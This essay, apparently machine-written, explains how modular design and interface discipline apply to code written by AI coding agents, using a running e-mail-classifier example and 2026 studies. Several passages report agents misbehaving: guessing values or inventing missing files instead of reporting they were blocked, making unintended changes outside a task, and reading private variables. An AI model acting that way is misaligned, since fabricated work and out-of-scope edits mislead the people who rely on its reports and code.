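# Modularity and interface discipline in systems built by AI agents

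## Modules, interfaces and code that no person has read

Modularity is the practice of building a software system from parts that people can understand, change and replace separately. Each part, called a module, has an interface that other parts use and internal code that they can ignore. Programmers adopted the practice because one person can't hold a large program in mind. The best-known rule of modularity comes from the computer scientist David Parnas, who argued in 1972 that each module should hide a design decision from the others.

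A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands by itself to finish a task. In late 2026 such agents write most of the code at leading AI laboratories, faster than the people there can read it. Some engineers now use modularity, an old practice, to reduce how much code people have to read. They divide a system into modules so that people can study what each module is supposed to do and how the modules connect, and leave the code inside unread. This requires interface discipline, which means writing down how modules may use one another, keeping those interfaces small, and allowing no other connections.

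### An experiment in four modules

Suppose a research team has 10,000 customer e-mails, each labelled with its topic, and wants a model to label new ones. The team's program has four modules. The Data module loads and cleans the e-mails, then splits them into 8,000 for training and 2,000 held out for testing. Train fits a model to the training e-mails. Evaluate measures how often the model labels the held-out e-mails correctly, and Report turns the result into tables and charts. Report uses Evaluate, Evaluate uses Train, and Train uses Data.

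The division into two groups matters because a model can memorise its training records, and a high score on memorised e-mails would be weak evidence of how well it handles new ones. Evaluate must therefore score the model on examples that Train never used, or the team can't rely on any conclusion it draws from the final chart.

A module's interface is everything another part must know or may assume in order to use it. This covers more than the names of its functions. If Data returns dates as text with the day before the month, and Train relies on that order, then the order is part of the interface whether or not anyone wrote it down. The implementation is the code inside the module, behind the interface. For the four modules the division looks like this:

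| Module | What the outside may rely on | What stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Two groups of records, with no record in both | File format, cleaning steps, method of dividing |
| Train | A trained model, and the held-out group passed on unused | Type of model, training settings |
| Evaluate | The share of held-out records that the model labels correctly | How it runs the model and counts the answers |
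| Report | Tables and charts of that score | Layout and wording |

One module depends on another when it cannot work without it. Dependencies can also be indirect. For example, Report never calls Data, but a fault in how Data divides the records can change the number in the chart. A system's architecture is its division into parts and the dependencies the team permits between them. Teams often write these down as dependency rules, such as "Data must not import Report". Importing a module means declaring in the code that one intends to use it.

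Programmers judge a division into modules by its coupling and cohesion. Coupling is how much one module relies on another's details. Evaluate is loosely coupled to Train if it needs only a model and a group of records, and tightly coupled if it works only with one type of model. Cohesion is how well a module's contents belong together. A Data module that also drew charts would have low cohesion, and someone looking for the chart code would have no reason to open it.

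### What a person would have to read

Suppose each module has 5,000 lines and each interface description fits on one page. A team member wants to check that the score comes from examples outside the model's training data.

With good boundaries, this person reads three pages. The page for Data describes two groups with no record in common. According to the page for Train, fitting uses only the first group and leaves the second unchanged. According to the page for Evaluate, the score comes only from the second group. If all three pages are accurate, the system meets the team's condition. The person has read none of the 20,000 lines and trusts that the code does what the pages describe. Tests can support some of that trust. A test is code that runs other code on a chosen input and checks the result. Here, a test could call Data and confirm that the two groups share no record number, though only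 for the inputs it tries.

Now suppose that Evaluate opens the original file of e-mails and picks 2,000 at random. The program runs without an error and the chart looks normal. But Train has already used 8,000 of the 10,000 records, so on average about 1,600 of the 2,000 e-mails in Evaluate's sample were also used for training, and the score mostly measures memorization. The shortcut doesn't appear on any interface page, and it may not show up in the import statements either, because two modules can depend on the same file without importing each other. If any module may read the raw records directly, the person has to search all 20,000 lines for places where this happens, and search again after each change.

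### How much agents write and how little people read

Developers usually review code through a pull request, a proposed set of changes to a shared codebase. Colleagues can inspect the changed lines, known as the diff, before someone merges them into the main version. This custom began when people wrote the code, slowly enough for reviewers to keep up.

That balance no longer exists at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The figure counts lines that reached production and that the company can attribute to Claude. Anthropic's leadership has put the share at 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put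 his company's share at roughly 80%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026). Line counts are a poor measure of the code's value, as Anthropic cautions, but they do show how much there is to read.

The volume has since grown. *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2026), which describes the company's new system for storing code, reports an average of about 2,500 merged changes per day in May and more than 30,000 in September. The second number seems to be a peak. The company's chart, reproduced in a post of the same title (Willison, 2026), shows about 17,000 a day in early September and a high of 30,401 on September 9, or roughly one change every three seconds around the clock. Reading each of that day's changes for five minutes would have taken more than 300 people a full working day.

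Anthropic's engineers have largely stopped trying to read code at that rate. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Osmani, Lunt and Wang, 2026) describes how the team reviews changes to Claude Code, about 90% of which Claude writes. Claude first runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the diff. Once the pull request is open, more agents search it for bugs and vote on one another's findings, while a separate pass looks for security faults. A classifier then estimates the risk, which determines whether two people, one person or nobody must review the change, though some parts of the code always require a person. The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one human involved, who may be the author.

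Osmani and colleagues report that from June to September the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, while the share that the team had to undo fell by more than 40%. This is evidence that having machines read the code instead of people did not cause a large increase in visible faults. It is weaker evidence about the kind of fault in the e-mail example, because a team undoes only the changes it knows to be bad, and nobody has a reason to investigate an inflated score. The post also distinguishes two purposes of code review, finding faults and spreading an understanding of the code among colleagues, and mainly discusses the first. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) addresses the second, highlighting the team's claim that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase.

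Even before this, people may have read code closely less often than the custom of review suggests. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 16% of the company's pull requests received substantive review comments before it introduced its automated reviewer, and 54% afterwards. The 16% is not the share that people read carefully, because a reviewer can study a change and have nothing to remark on. But the post also mentions customers whose developers skim many pull requests because they lack time.

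OpenAI has gone further in at least one project. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a product of about a million lines, all written by agents, for which human review of pull requests is optional. Most software developers rely on agents less than the laboratories do. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) cites an estimate that 22% to 29% of active projects on GitHub showed traces of agent use by early 2026. A trace can be a single commit, so even in those projects people may still write and read most of the code.

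### The proposal

Opinions differ on whether unread code is a problem. The blog post *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* describes one camp that expects "dark software factories", where nobody inspects source code, just as few programmers now inspect the machine instructions their tools generate. The other camp replies that people sometimes have to debug the code or audit it for legal compliance, and need to be able to reason about what it does. Clear code also helps the agents, which otherwise fill their limited working context with unnecessary text.

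The proposal examined here is a compromise between them. People understand and control the module boundaries, deciding what the modules are, what each one must do and which others it may use. Agents may write and rewrite all the code behind the interfaces, provided it still does what the interfaces specify. Lopopolo describes this policy in management terms as "enforce boundaries centrally, allow autonomy locally". In the e-mail experiment, the team would keep control of four interface pages and three permitted dependencies. An agent could replace the whole of Train overnight with a different type of model, and nobody would need to read the new code to know how it connects to the rest.

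Its appeal is mostly that the amount a person has to read grows with the number and size of the interfaces, and no longer with the number of lines behind them. If an agent writes 15,000 lines for Train where 5,000 would do, the team still has only three pages to read. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?* finds that agents commonly produce two to three times as much code as a task needs. The saving disappears if the interfaces grow along with the code.

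A second argument comes from Laycock (2026), chief technology officer of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, who writes in *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code* that engineers need "to understand systems, not diffs". On this view, a person who approves one diff after another may understand each change without understanding how the system fits together. Laycock would reserve human review for exceptional changes, such as those that fundamentally alter the architecture, cross a sensitive security boundary or could cause widespread damage. Interface changes would often qualify, unlike most changes to the code behind an interface.

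Laycock is responding to Brian Houck of the software-analytics company DX, who fears that software will grow while the people responsible for it understand less and less of why it works as it does. This is a serious worry for the proposal too. Houck values code review partly because it slows this loss of understanding. Laycock accepts the danger but doubts that compulsory review does much to prevent it. Good boundaries are only one of the remedies in Laycock's essay, along with designing together, programming in pairs and sharing the work of running the system. The proposal relies on boundaries more heavily, since they become the main thing that people understand, and so two separate questions need answers.

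One question is whether the code keeps to its intended module boundaries. Suppose an agent is told to make Evaluate faster. It finds that Data keeps its held-out records in a file, and changes Evaluate to read that file directly. The tests pass and the score is still correct, but the code now has four dependencies, while the team's diagram shows three. A month later, another agent changes how Data divides the records and saves the new groups under a different name. Evaluate keeps reading the old file, which includes records that Train now uses for training. This is called boundary erosion. The code no longer follows its intended division into modules, so the diagram no longer describes the system accurately.

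First-hand reports disagree on how well agents keep code modular when left to themselves. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that many of its staff consider Claude's code roughly as good as human code there, including in whether another engineer can understand it and build on it. *What is the quality of software that AI writes?*, based mostly on Python work with OpenAI's agent Codex, reports that Codex had no sense of when to split a file, even one of more than 10,000 lines, and that it rewrote similar helper functions in different modules. Both reports are impressions of different models working on different code, and neither measures what happens to module boundaries over hundreds of edits. Lopopolo says OpenAI does not yet know how the architecture of a system written wholly by agents will hold up over years.

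Knowing the boundaries may not be enough, even when every one of them holds. If 500 of the team's e-mails are in the file twice, under different record numbers, Data can divide the 10,000 records at random and put no record in both groups, as its interface requires, and still separate some of the copies. Each pair has a 32% chance of being split between the groups (0.8 × 0.2, doubled because either copy may be the held-out one), so about 160 of the 2,000 held-out e-mails have an exact copy in the training group. No module has bypassed an interface, and a test that compares record numbers passes. Yet the person who read the three pages wrongly believes that Evaluate scores the model only on e-mails that were not used to train it. A stricter guarantee from Data, that e-mails with the same text always go in the same group, would have prevented this, but somebody would first have had to think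 of duplicates.

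## Information hiding: choosing what each module keeps to itself

Reading three interface pages instead of 20,000 lines only works if the boundaries are in the right places, and a team can divide the same program in many ways. Information hiding, the rule that each module should hide a design decision, is a way to choose among them. If no other module relies on that decision, a team can change it by editing only one module. The argument for this rule comes from *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972). Textbooks of the time recommended modules with well-defined interfaces but seldom explained how to choose the modules. Parnas divided one small program in two ways and examined how design changes would affect each version.

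### One index program, divided twice

The program produces a keyword-in-context index, which lets a reader find a title by any word in it. For each line of text, it makes every "circular shift" by repeatedly moving the first word to the end. For example, "managing software projects" also becomes "software projects managing" and "projects managing software". It then prints all the shifts of all the lines in alphabetical order. Parnas estimates that a good programmer could write it in a week or two, but the paper treats it as if it were a large project.

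The first version has a module for each processing step. Input reads the lines and stores them in memory, packing four characters into each machine word (the unit of memory the computer handles at once). Circular Shift builds a table that lists the original line number and starting memory address of each shift. Alphabetizing sorts that table. Output uses the sorted table and the stored text to print the index, and Master Control runs the other four in turn. Parnas thought most programmers would propose roughly this division.

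In the second version, a module called Line Storage holds the text, and the other modules can reach it only through functions. The function CHAR(r, w, c) returns character *c* of word *w* in line *r* without revealing how or where the module stores it. The Circular Shifter has a similar function for the shifted lines, which works whether or not memory holds a full list of the shifts. The Alphabetizer's function ITH(i) returns the index of the shift that comes *i*th in alphabetical order. The Input, Output and Master Control modules remain but use these functions.

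Suppose the text becomes too large to keep in memory. In the first version every module has to change, because they all work directly with the stored characters. In the second, only Line Storage changes. Or suppose the programmers decide to write out the shifts in full instead of keeping a table of addresses. In the first version this affects Circular Shift, Alphabetizing and Output, which all use the table, while in the second it affects only the Circular Shifter. Parnas lists five likely changes:

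| Decision that changes | Modules to change, divided by step | Modules to change, divided by hidden decision |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | 1 | 1 |
| Keeping all lines in memory | All 5 | 1 |
| Packing four characters to a machine word | All 5 | 1 |
| Keeping a table of shifts instead of the shifts themselves | 3 | 1 |
| Sorting everything at once, before printing | At least 2 | 1 |

These counts come from reasoning about the two designs, not from timing programmers as they made the changes. The list also favours the second version, which Parnas had designed around such decisions, and other changes can still affect several modules. *The Secret History of Information Hiding* (Parnas, 2002) describes one that had gone almost unnoticed for thirty years. Sorting would be much faster if the program ranked the words once and then compared their ranks as integers. But every module was written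 on the assumption that the data consists of character strings, so this improvement can't be made by changing only one module.

The two versions could even be identical once assembled into a running program, with the same data layout and algorithms. They differ in how people divide the work and in what each module's code may assume about the rest. Tests that only run the program therefore can't show whether its design hides its decisions.

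### What a module's secret is

Programmers call a design decision a module's "secret" if no other module relies on it, even though anyone may read the code. To check whether a decision is secret, one can ask which modules would have to change if the team reversed it. Only the module that hides the decision should have to.

*The Modular Structure of Complex Systems* (Parnas, Clements and Weiss, 1985) applies information hiding to the flight software of the A-7E, a US Navy aircraft. Its rule is that details likely to change independently belong in separate modules, and interfaces contain only assumptions that are unlikely to change. The paper distinguishes a primary secret, which is information given to the designer, such as the data format of a particular sensor, from a secondary secret, which is a choice the designer makes while building the module. In the e-mail experiment, the format in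 which the company exports its e-mails would be a primary secret of Data, and the way Data stores them after cleaning would be a secondary one.

Even a careful designer can put too much in an interface. Parnas's second version specified the order in which the Circular Shifter lists its shifts, although the other modules didn't need this. That ruled out a Circular Shifter that produced the shifts in alphabetical order, which would have left the Alphabetizer with nothing to do. Parnas called specifying the order a design error. Information hiding concerns what an interface should leave out, which is a separate question from how much a "deep" module can do behind a small interface.

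A step in the e-mail pipeline can have its own secret, such as Data's method of dividing the records, even though a design made of processing steps (Data, Train, Evaluate and Report) may look like the kind Parnas warned against. Problems arise when a decision affects more than one step. For example, the program has to convert each e-mail from text into numbers for the model, both when it fits the model and when it scores it. If Train and Evaluate each contain the conversion, an agent that improves it only in Train makes the score wrong without causing an error. Train could instead return a model that accepts plain text and converts it internally. The conversion is then Train's secret, and Evaluate needs no copy.

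Choosing a module's secrets requires predicting what will change, and Parnas admits that he expected changes in some facts that had fundamental reasons to stay the same. Designers also make the opposite mistake, for example by assuming that local telephone numbers will always have the same length.

### Files, private fields and separate services

Splitting code into files doesn't hide anything by itself. The first index program would fit into five files, each with a clear task, but a change to the storage format would still affect all of them.

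Private fields help more. A private field is a variable that only the code inside a module is supposed to use. Some languages enforce this, while Python programmers signal it by starting the name with an underscore. But a module's public functions can still expose a decision. Suppose the e-mails have three topics, Billing, Delivery and Returns, which Data stores in a private field as 0, 1 and 2, in alphabetical order. A public function returns these numbers, Evaluate calculates a score for each, and Report labels the chart from its own list of names in the same order. If the team renames Billing to Payments, Delivery becomes 0 and Payments becomes 1. Report then prints Delivery's score under the wrong name, even though it never accessed the private field. Data could have hidden the numbering by returning names.

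Parnas built the first information-hiding programs in early versions of Fortran, without special language features for the purpose. Object-oriented languages, which group data with the functions that use it, later made such features common. In Parnas's view, the languages' worst effect was to distract programmers from design, because many assumed that using the language was enough.

Running modules as separate services, programs that call one another over a network, doesn't guarantee information hiding either. Parnas and colleagues distinguish how the code is divided from how the running system is divided, since one module may run as several processes and one process may use code from several modules. If Data and Report ran on different machines, they would still both depend on the order of the topics, and the mistake would probably be harder to trace.

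Parnas saw a similar failure at the electronics company Philips around 1970. A database expert drew the layout of an internal data structure on a napkin for a colleague who was writing a compiler. The compiler team copied the napkin and relied on it. The layout later changed, but nobody updated the napkin, and the two products failed when the company put them together. The products had separate teams and code, but both depended on the same design decision, which neither had hidden.

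### Whether agents hide decisions or only divide files

AI-written code often looks modular. In *AI-Generated Smells*, Zhu, Tsantalis and Rigby (2026) use "Modular Mirage" for code that agents have divided into files without separating its responsibilities. They used PyExamine, an analysis tool for Python, to search for "code smells", patterns that often indicate poor design. One of their two experiments used MetaGPT, a framework in which several agents play roles such as architect and engineer. MetaGPT generated 20 projects from four increasingly complex prompts for each of five applications, including a Pac-Man game and an online bookstore. The agents all used Qwen-Coder 480B, an open model from 2025.

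Every prompt asked for a modular program, because in early trials without explicit constraints the agents often wrote a single long script. The agents then did create separate files, but the most common smells included scattered functionality, where related behaviour is spread over several files, and unstable dependencies, where a module relies on others that are more likely to change than it is. Scattered functionality is roughly what one would expect if several modules shared a decision that one of them should have hidden. But PyExamine can detect this only from patterns in the code, and it makes mistakes. In their other experiment, on small programs, the researchers checked its results by hand and set aside two types of smell as unreliable.

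Zhu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.94 between a project's lines of code and its number of architectural smells, the smells that involve dependencies between large parts. A value of 1 would mean that ranking the projects by size and by number of smells gives the same order. For the number of files, the correlation is 0.72. They conclude that quality falls as volume grows, but their figures don't establish this, because they use the total number of smells, and a program twice as long has about twice as many places for one. The number of smells per thousand lines would be a better test.

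The study compared models with humans only on small programs, where five models solved 90 programming-contest problems, each in a single file. Qwen-Coder 480B wrote 11 overlong functions and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote five, while a sample of human solutions had one and Llama 3.3 wrote none. The human solutions had variables shared across a class that only some of its functions used, a fault the models avoided. These results provide little evidence about boundaries between modules, and the 20 larger projects had no human versions, so the study can't show that people would have hidden decisions better.

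Its evidence on prompting is also limited. A more detailed prompt for the contest problems raised the number of overlong functions from 11 to 13 for Qwen-Coder and from five to eight for Gemini, but that prompt also required the core logic to be inside one function, which may have made the functions longer. In the larger projects, more detailed prompts had no significant effect on any group of code smells. Most of the added detail described features, such as coins and a menu in a game, while the request for modularity stayed much the same. The experiment therefore didn't test whether more detailed instructions about the design itself would improve it.

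*Beyond Functional Correctness* (Kashif, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined bigger programs. One researcher guided Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, in building ten applications feature by feature, and wrote no code by hand. The programs averaged 16,965 lines in 114 files and met 91% of their requirements. The analysis tool CodeScene found 1,305 design issues, or about 8 per thousand lines. A second tool, SonarQube, found 3,193, or about 19 per thousand lines, after the researchers removed 1,612 false alarms. CodeScene's largest categories were duplicated code (383), complex functions (377) and long functions (171).

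Many of these problems lie inside modules. In a vocabulary app, for example, the functions that generate easy, medium and hard quizzes repeat nearly the same logic. Together with their helper functions, they contain about 150 duplicated lines and only 30 unique ones. Correcting the shared logic means editing three places in the same file, but the rest of the app need not change. In terms of information hiding, this is less serious than Report's private copy of the topic order. Kashif and colleagues acknowledge that their tools work better on functions and files than on whole architectures, and may miss inappropriate coupling or unclear module boundaries. They also cite earlier research that found duplication among the most common problems in human-written systems.

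In *The Modular Imperative*, Kravchuk-Kirilyuk, Graciolli and Amin (2025) examined boundaries directly in a much smaller set of experiments. They had Cursor, running Claude Sonnet 4, edit a to-do app of about 100 lines in four files, and ran each edit twice. When asked for a new module that counts tasks by status, the agent wrote a tidy separate file, but in one of the two runs its code read the private variables of the module that stores the tasks, although public functions were available. If that module later stored its tasks differently, the new one could stop working. Another request concerned only one file, but in one run the agent changed all four.

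When asked for a way to filter tasks, the agent changed fewer files if the prompt included "Respect modularity", but it kept to one file only when also told to implement nothing beyond the request. A written specification of the app's structure, in a language called Rubric, kept the edits within the intended modules and prevented any use of private variables. Two runs on a toy program are thin evidence, though, and Graciolli works at Midspiral, the company behind Rubric. Rubric was less successful when the agent had to build a mock blog dashboard from scratch. The agent produced separate components with consistent interfaces, but also hidden dependencies between them and copies of the same sample data that someone had to keep in sync by hand. The code was four times as long as a version written without Rubric and had no extra functionality.

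Kravchuk-Kirilyuk and colleagues use these results to argue that modularity should be a goal of code generation. They say programmers currently have to ask for it through careful prompts or extra tools, which work inconsistently. They want developers to train models on examples that reward restraint, and to give the models rules, such as a ban on new dependencies for a certain module. They also propose benchmarks that compare modular and undivided versions of the same program. The main difficulty, which they accept, is that the best division depends on the project and the language, and can change with the requirements. A model could learn to leave private variables alone in every project, but to choose well what a module should hide, it would also need to know what a particular team is likely to change.

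More recent agents seem to respect the most visible part of an interface. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of unwanted changes by coding agents, reports that agents altered a function's signature (its name, inputs and outputs) in fewer than 5% of cases almost everywhere, but made unintended changes to the code inside functions in up to 59% of cases. A stable signature is useful but is only part of the interface, since the signature of Data's function for topics stays the same when the meaning of the numbers changes.

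### When an agent can edit fifty files at once

Parnas counted modules in his table because changing five used to take much more work than changing one, but an agent can edit fifty files in minutes. The blog post *Maintainability in the age of coding agents* raises the question of whether maintainability still matters if a model can regenerate a whole system. On this view, information hiding saves labour that now takes agents little time.

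The objection is partly right. An agent could change how the first index program packs its characters about as easily as it could change the second, and many omissions in such an edit would cause an immediate error. But the agent still needs to know what the change affects. Suppose the team asks an agent to rename Billing to Payments. It searches the code, finds the old name in Data and Report, and replaces it in both. Data now numbers the topics in the order Delivery, Payments, Returns, while Report lists them as Payments, Delivery, Returns. The program runs, but the chart shows the Delivery score under Payments and the Payments score under Delivery. The agent edited every file it needed to, but it didn't know that the two lists must have the same order.

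*The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when agents lack such facts. Its tasks used eight values, each recorded in one file and needed for the work in others, and four tests depended on each value. With all eight values available, agents passed 32 tests. With two, four, six or eight removed, they typically passed 24, 16, 8 or none. The agents often continued without the missing values. When all eight were missing, they reported being blocked in 17 of 46 runs. Claude Opus did so in all eight of its runs and GPT-5 in none of its eight. The agents that continued often guessed a value or invented the missing file.

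The agents in this experiment could not recover the missing values, but agents in a real project can usually find them by reading more code. Mohammadi and colleagues also found that a fact was as useful 128,000 characters away from the edit as right beside it. An agent that has read everything relevant may therefore do well even in a badly divided program. But it has to know what is relevant, and *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* reports that agents tend to act before reading the code their task depends on. Information hiding reduces the number of facts they need. For example, if Data returned topic names, an agent could rename a topic without knowing anything about Report.

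*On the value of old principles* argues that information hiding would remain useful even if a model could take in an entire project at once, because it also limits how much a person has to know. A team member who has read the interface pages still has an accurate picture of the system after a change inside one module, but after a change to fifty files they have to check whether any of those pages are now wrong.

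Information hiding can make large systems harder to maintain. The A-7E design had hundreds of modules, and Parnas and colleagues realised that maintainers who knew little about most of them would have trouble finding the right one to change. They wrote a "module guide", which arranges the modules in a tree and describes each by its secret. Such a guide also records the reasons for the division. Parnas later saw companies where maintenance programmers reversed good design decisions because nobody had explained the reasons for them. A coding agent that starts a session without the guide is in much the same position as those programmers.

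## Narrow interfaces and how well agents design them

The width of an interface is the number of things users have to know about the module, whether or not anyone has written them down. Each decision the module hides makes the interface narrower. Suppose Evaluate has a single function, score(), which takes no inputs and returns a percentage. This interface is wider than it looks, because users also have to know four things that the function's name, inputs and output don't show. score() works only after Train has saved its model in a shared folder. If the folder is empty, it returns 0 instead of an error. It takes 40 minutes, so Report can't call it every time someone opens the chart. It also writes the wrongly labelled e-mails to a file, which Report needs for one of its tables.

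John Ousterhout's lecture notes *Modular Design* (2018) separate the formal part of an interface, such as function signatures and public variables, from the informal part, such as side effects and restrictions on use. Tools can check the formal part because it is in the code, but programmers can describe the informal part only in comments. Both parts add to the interface's width. There is no agreed way to count width (twenty error codes might be one fact or twenty), so it is more useful for comparing two designs of the same module than as an absolute measurement.

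### Deep and shallow modules

An interface can also be narrow because the module does almost nothing. Ousterhout therefore weighs the complexity that a module's interface imposes on its users against the functionality the module provides. A deep module does a lot behind a small interface, while a shallow one has a complicated interface, does little, or both.

Ousterhout's standard example of depth is file access in the Unix operating system. Programs use five basic functions: open, read, write, lseek (which moves to another position in the file) and close. These hide the code that finds the file on the disk, checks permissions, keeps recently used data in memory and handles several programs using the same file. The functions also work for devices such as terminals and tape drives, which had separate functions in earlier systems.

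Ousterhout's example of a shallow module is a linked list, a chain of items in which each points to the next, because calling its functions is hardly easier than writing the code oneself. He uses the term "classitis" for the habit of dividing a program into many such modules, each with its own interface to learn, and blames courses that teach students to keep every module small. A module of 2,000 lines is fine if its interface is simple.

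Ousterhout's advice to build deep modules suits code that nobody reads. Someone who studies only interfaces can understand one deep module of 5,000 lines with less work than ten shallow modules of 500 lines each. Ousterhout also wants a module's writers to solve hard problems inside it so that its users don't have to, and that extra work is less of a burden when an agent does it.

### Why a short list of functions can be wide

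Toomey (2018), in *Unix APIs*, quotes a review of Ousterhout's book by the programmer James Koppel, who thinks the five Unix functions only look simple. The function `open` can return 20 different error codes and takes a number called "flags" that combines many options, including exactly one from a certain group of five. Researchers who tried to describe `open` exactly needed more than 3,000 words, or over 200 lines of formal logic, plus another 70 lines for how `open` and `close` interact.

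In *Book Review*, an online discussion with Ousterhout, Koppel (2018) warned that one could simplify every Unix function by assuming that errors never happen. The program might cause no trouble for a long time, but it would be wrong. Ousterhout accepted that ignoring such details can lead to mistakes, but replied that the details seldom matter and that nobody could work if they had to keep every special case in mind. In his view, a good description would give most users only what they need and keep the rest available for the few who need more. He also objected to judging each function by how simple its exact description is, because this would favour many tiny functions whose combined interfaces are harder to learn.

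The two partly describe different users. Ousterhout's chapter *Modules Should Be Deep* asks for interfaces that are simple "for the common use cases", and a short script that reads one file is such a case. But someone who wants to know whether the e-mail pipeline could lose records when the disk is full has to know about the error codes. A team that trusts code it hasn't read will often have questions like that, so it can't judge an interface by the number of functions.

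Even an exact description wouldn't limit what users rely on. *Software Engineering at Google* discusses Hyrum's law, the engineer Hyrum Wright's observation that once a module has enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody", whatever the documentation promises.

*Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law*, a 2021 blog post, gives an example from Java. A HashMap stores values under keys, and its documentation warns that the entries may come out in any order. In practice the order stays the same for years, so a programmer can write a test that expects foo, bar and baz in that order, and the test passes. When a new version of Java changes the order, the test fails even though the code it checks is still correct. A large company may have thousands of places in its code that depend on the order. The team in the post solved the problem by making the order random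 each time a program starts, so that nobody could rely on it. Programs can still depend on the randomness itself, and Google's book mentions some that use it as a source of random numbers.

The law may still apply to the four modules of the e-mail pipeline, even though each has only one or two users, because agents often read the source code of the modules they use and can come to rely on details that a reader of the documentation would never notice. In the to-do app experiment, one agent used another module's private variables although public functions were available.

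### LibraryDesignBench

If much of an interface is invisible, one way to judge it is to watch others use it. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this with a benchmark called LibraryDesignBench. A library is a module, or a group of modules, packaged for use in many programs. The benchmark has 15 library-design tasks in Python, TypeScript, Rust and Haskell, and 242 programming problems for trying out the resulting libraries.

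In each task, a designer agent receives a list of what a library must do and two or three example programs that will use it. The agent chooses the functions, their names and how they fit together. It has four hours and no internet access. One task is to design "clirs", a Rust library that interprets the options people type after a command, such as --verbose. Each task has a human-written counterpart in real use, which for clirs is the library clap.

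Three less capable agents (DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and GLM 5.3 Flash) then write programs with the finished library. They have an hour and $2.50 for each problem, and are told to let the library do as much of the work as possible. Each designer builds three separate libraries per task, so the three agents write a total of 2,178 programs per designer.

Each program receives a score:

score = q² × ρ

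Here *q* is the share of tests that the program passes, and ρ (rho) is its simplicity compared with a reference solution that experts wrote using the human-written library. The researchers calculate ρ from four measures: lines of code, two measures of how much the code branches, and Halstead volume, which grows with the number and variety of names and operators. For each measure, they divide the reference's value by the program's and count any ratio above 1 as 1. They then average the four ratios, so a program whose value is twice the reference's on every measure has a simplicity of 0.5.

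Because the formula squares *q*, failed tests are expensive. A program as simple as the reference that passes 80% of its tests scores 0.8² × 1 = 0.64. One that passes every test but is 1.5 times the reference's size scores slightly more, 1² × 1/1.5 = 0.67. A library's score is the average over all problems and all three user agents, multiplied by 100. The table shows some of the results:

| Who wrote the library | Score | Tests passed | Simplicity | Cost per program |
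|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 86.6% | 64.5 | $0.17 |
| Fable 5.1 | 47.5 | 86.1% | 62.7 | $0.20 |
| People (production library) | 46.6 | 85.4% | 61.5 | $0.24 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45.1 | 85.7% | 58.7 | $0.16 |
| No library | 34.4 | 86.4% | 46.3 | $0.10 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 31.2 | 84.9% | 42.0 | $0.18 |

Opus 5.5's libraries scored 2.3 points higher than the human-written ones, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. Fable 5.1's smaller lead is within the margin of error, and the other nine designer set-ups scored lower than the human-written libraries. DeepSeek V4 Pro's libraries led to scores three points lower than using no library at all, and in Haskell about 70% of designer-task pairings also scored lower than using no library.

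The user agents passed about 85% of the tests whichever library they had, and 86.4% with no library. Without one, they wrote the missing functions themselves, which cost less. A good library did make their programs shorter. But the experiment ends when the programs are finished, before anyone has to change a library, so the scores don't show whether the agents hid the right decisions.

In 11 of the 15 tasks, the agents reproduced the design of the human-written library. In the clirs task, for example, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 copied clap's style of describing each option through a chain of function calls, rather than its shorter style, in which the programmer declares a data type and the library works out the options from it. Since the agents were offline, they presumably remembered clap from their training.

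This makes the scores a limited guide to how well agents would design a team's own modules. Every task in the benchmark has a mature library, but nobody has published a well-known design for the Data module of a particular e-mail experiment. The result shows that agents can rebuild a good interface they have probably seen before, but it is weaker evidence that they can invent one. The designers also had a small advantage over the human-written libraries. Their two or three example programs came from the problems used for scoring, so they could fit their libraries to those problems, which may explain part of Opus 5.5's lead.

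### Where the agents' interfaces went wrong

Orlanski and colleagues audited 810 programs to find out why they were longer than necessary. The programs used libraries by six of the designers, and each had passed some tests, failed at least one and was larger than the reference solution. For each program, the researchers looked for the smallest change to the library that would have avoided the extra code.

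A rigid or awkward interface was the cause in 64% of cases. The library had roughly the right function, but the user agent couldn't adapt it or had to write too much code around it. A missing capability was the cause in only 14% of cases. In most of the rest, the library could do the job but the user agent didn't find out how.

Some of these faults are familiar from Ousterhout. In 61 cases, using the library took at least as much code as doing the work by hand, which is almost the definition of a shallow module. In another 162, user agents had to connect several steps that no single function combined. The most common cause, with 215 cases, was instead an interface that was too narrow. A function fixed something its callers needed to choose, such as the order of results, the rounding or the output format, and gave them no way to change it.

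The same mistake could lead to boundary erosion in the e-mail pipeline. Suppose Data always divides the e-mails at random, and the team later wants all of a customer's e-mails in the same group. If Data has no setting for this, an agent working on Train may read the original file and divide the e-mails itself. Ousterhout advises building only what is needed today but making the interface general enough for other uses.

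Designers can follow a specification too closely, as a case from clirs shows. Many command-line programs accept a shortened option, so that --verb works as --verbose if no other option starts with those letters. The specification asked for a full-featured library but did not mention this feature by name, and 24 of the 33 libraries had no easy way to provide it. On problems that needed it, those libraries scored 16.7 points lower than the others. The missing feature may not explain the whole gap, because the designers who thought of it may also have made their libraries better in other ways.

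The audit also looked at why the same 810 programs failed tests. The most common cause of failure, with 188 cases, was that the user agent found the right function but missed a fact it needed to use the function correctly, such as a default setting or a step it had to do first. The purpose of a contract is to state these informal parts of an interface.

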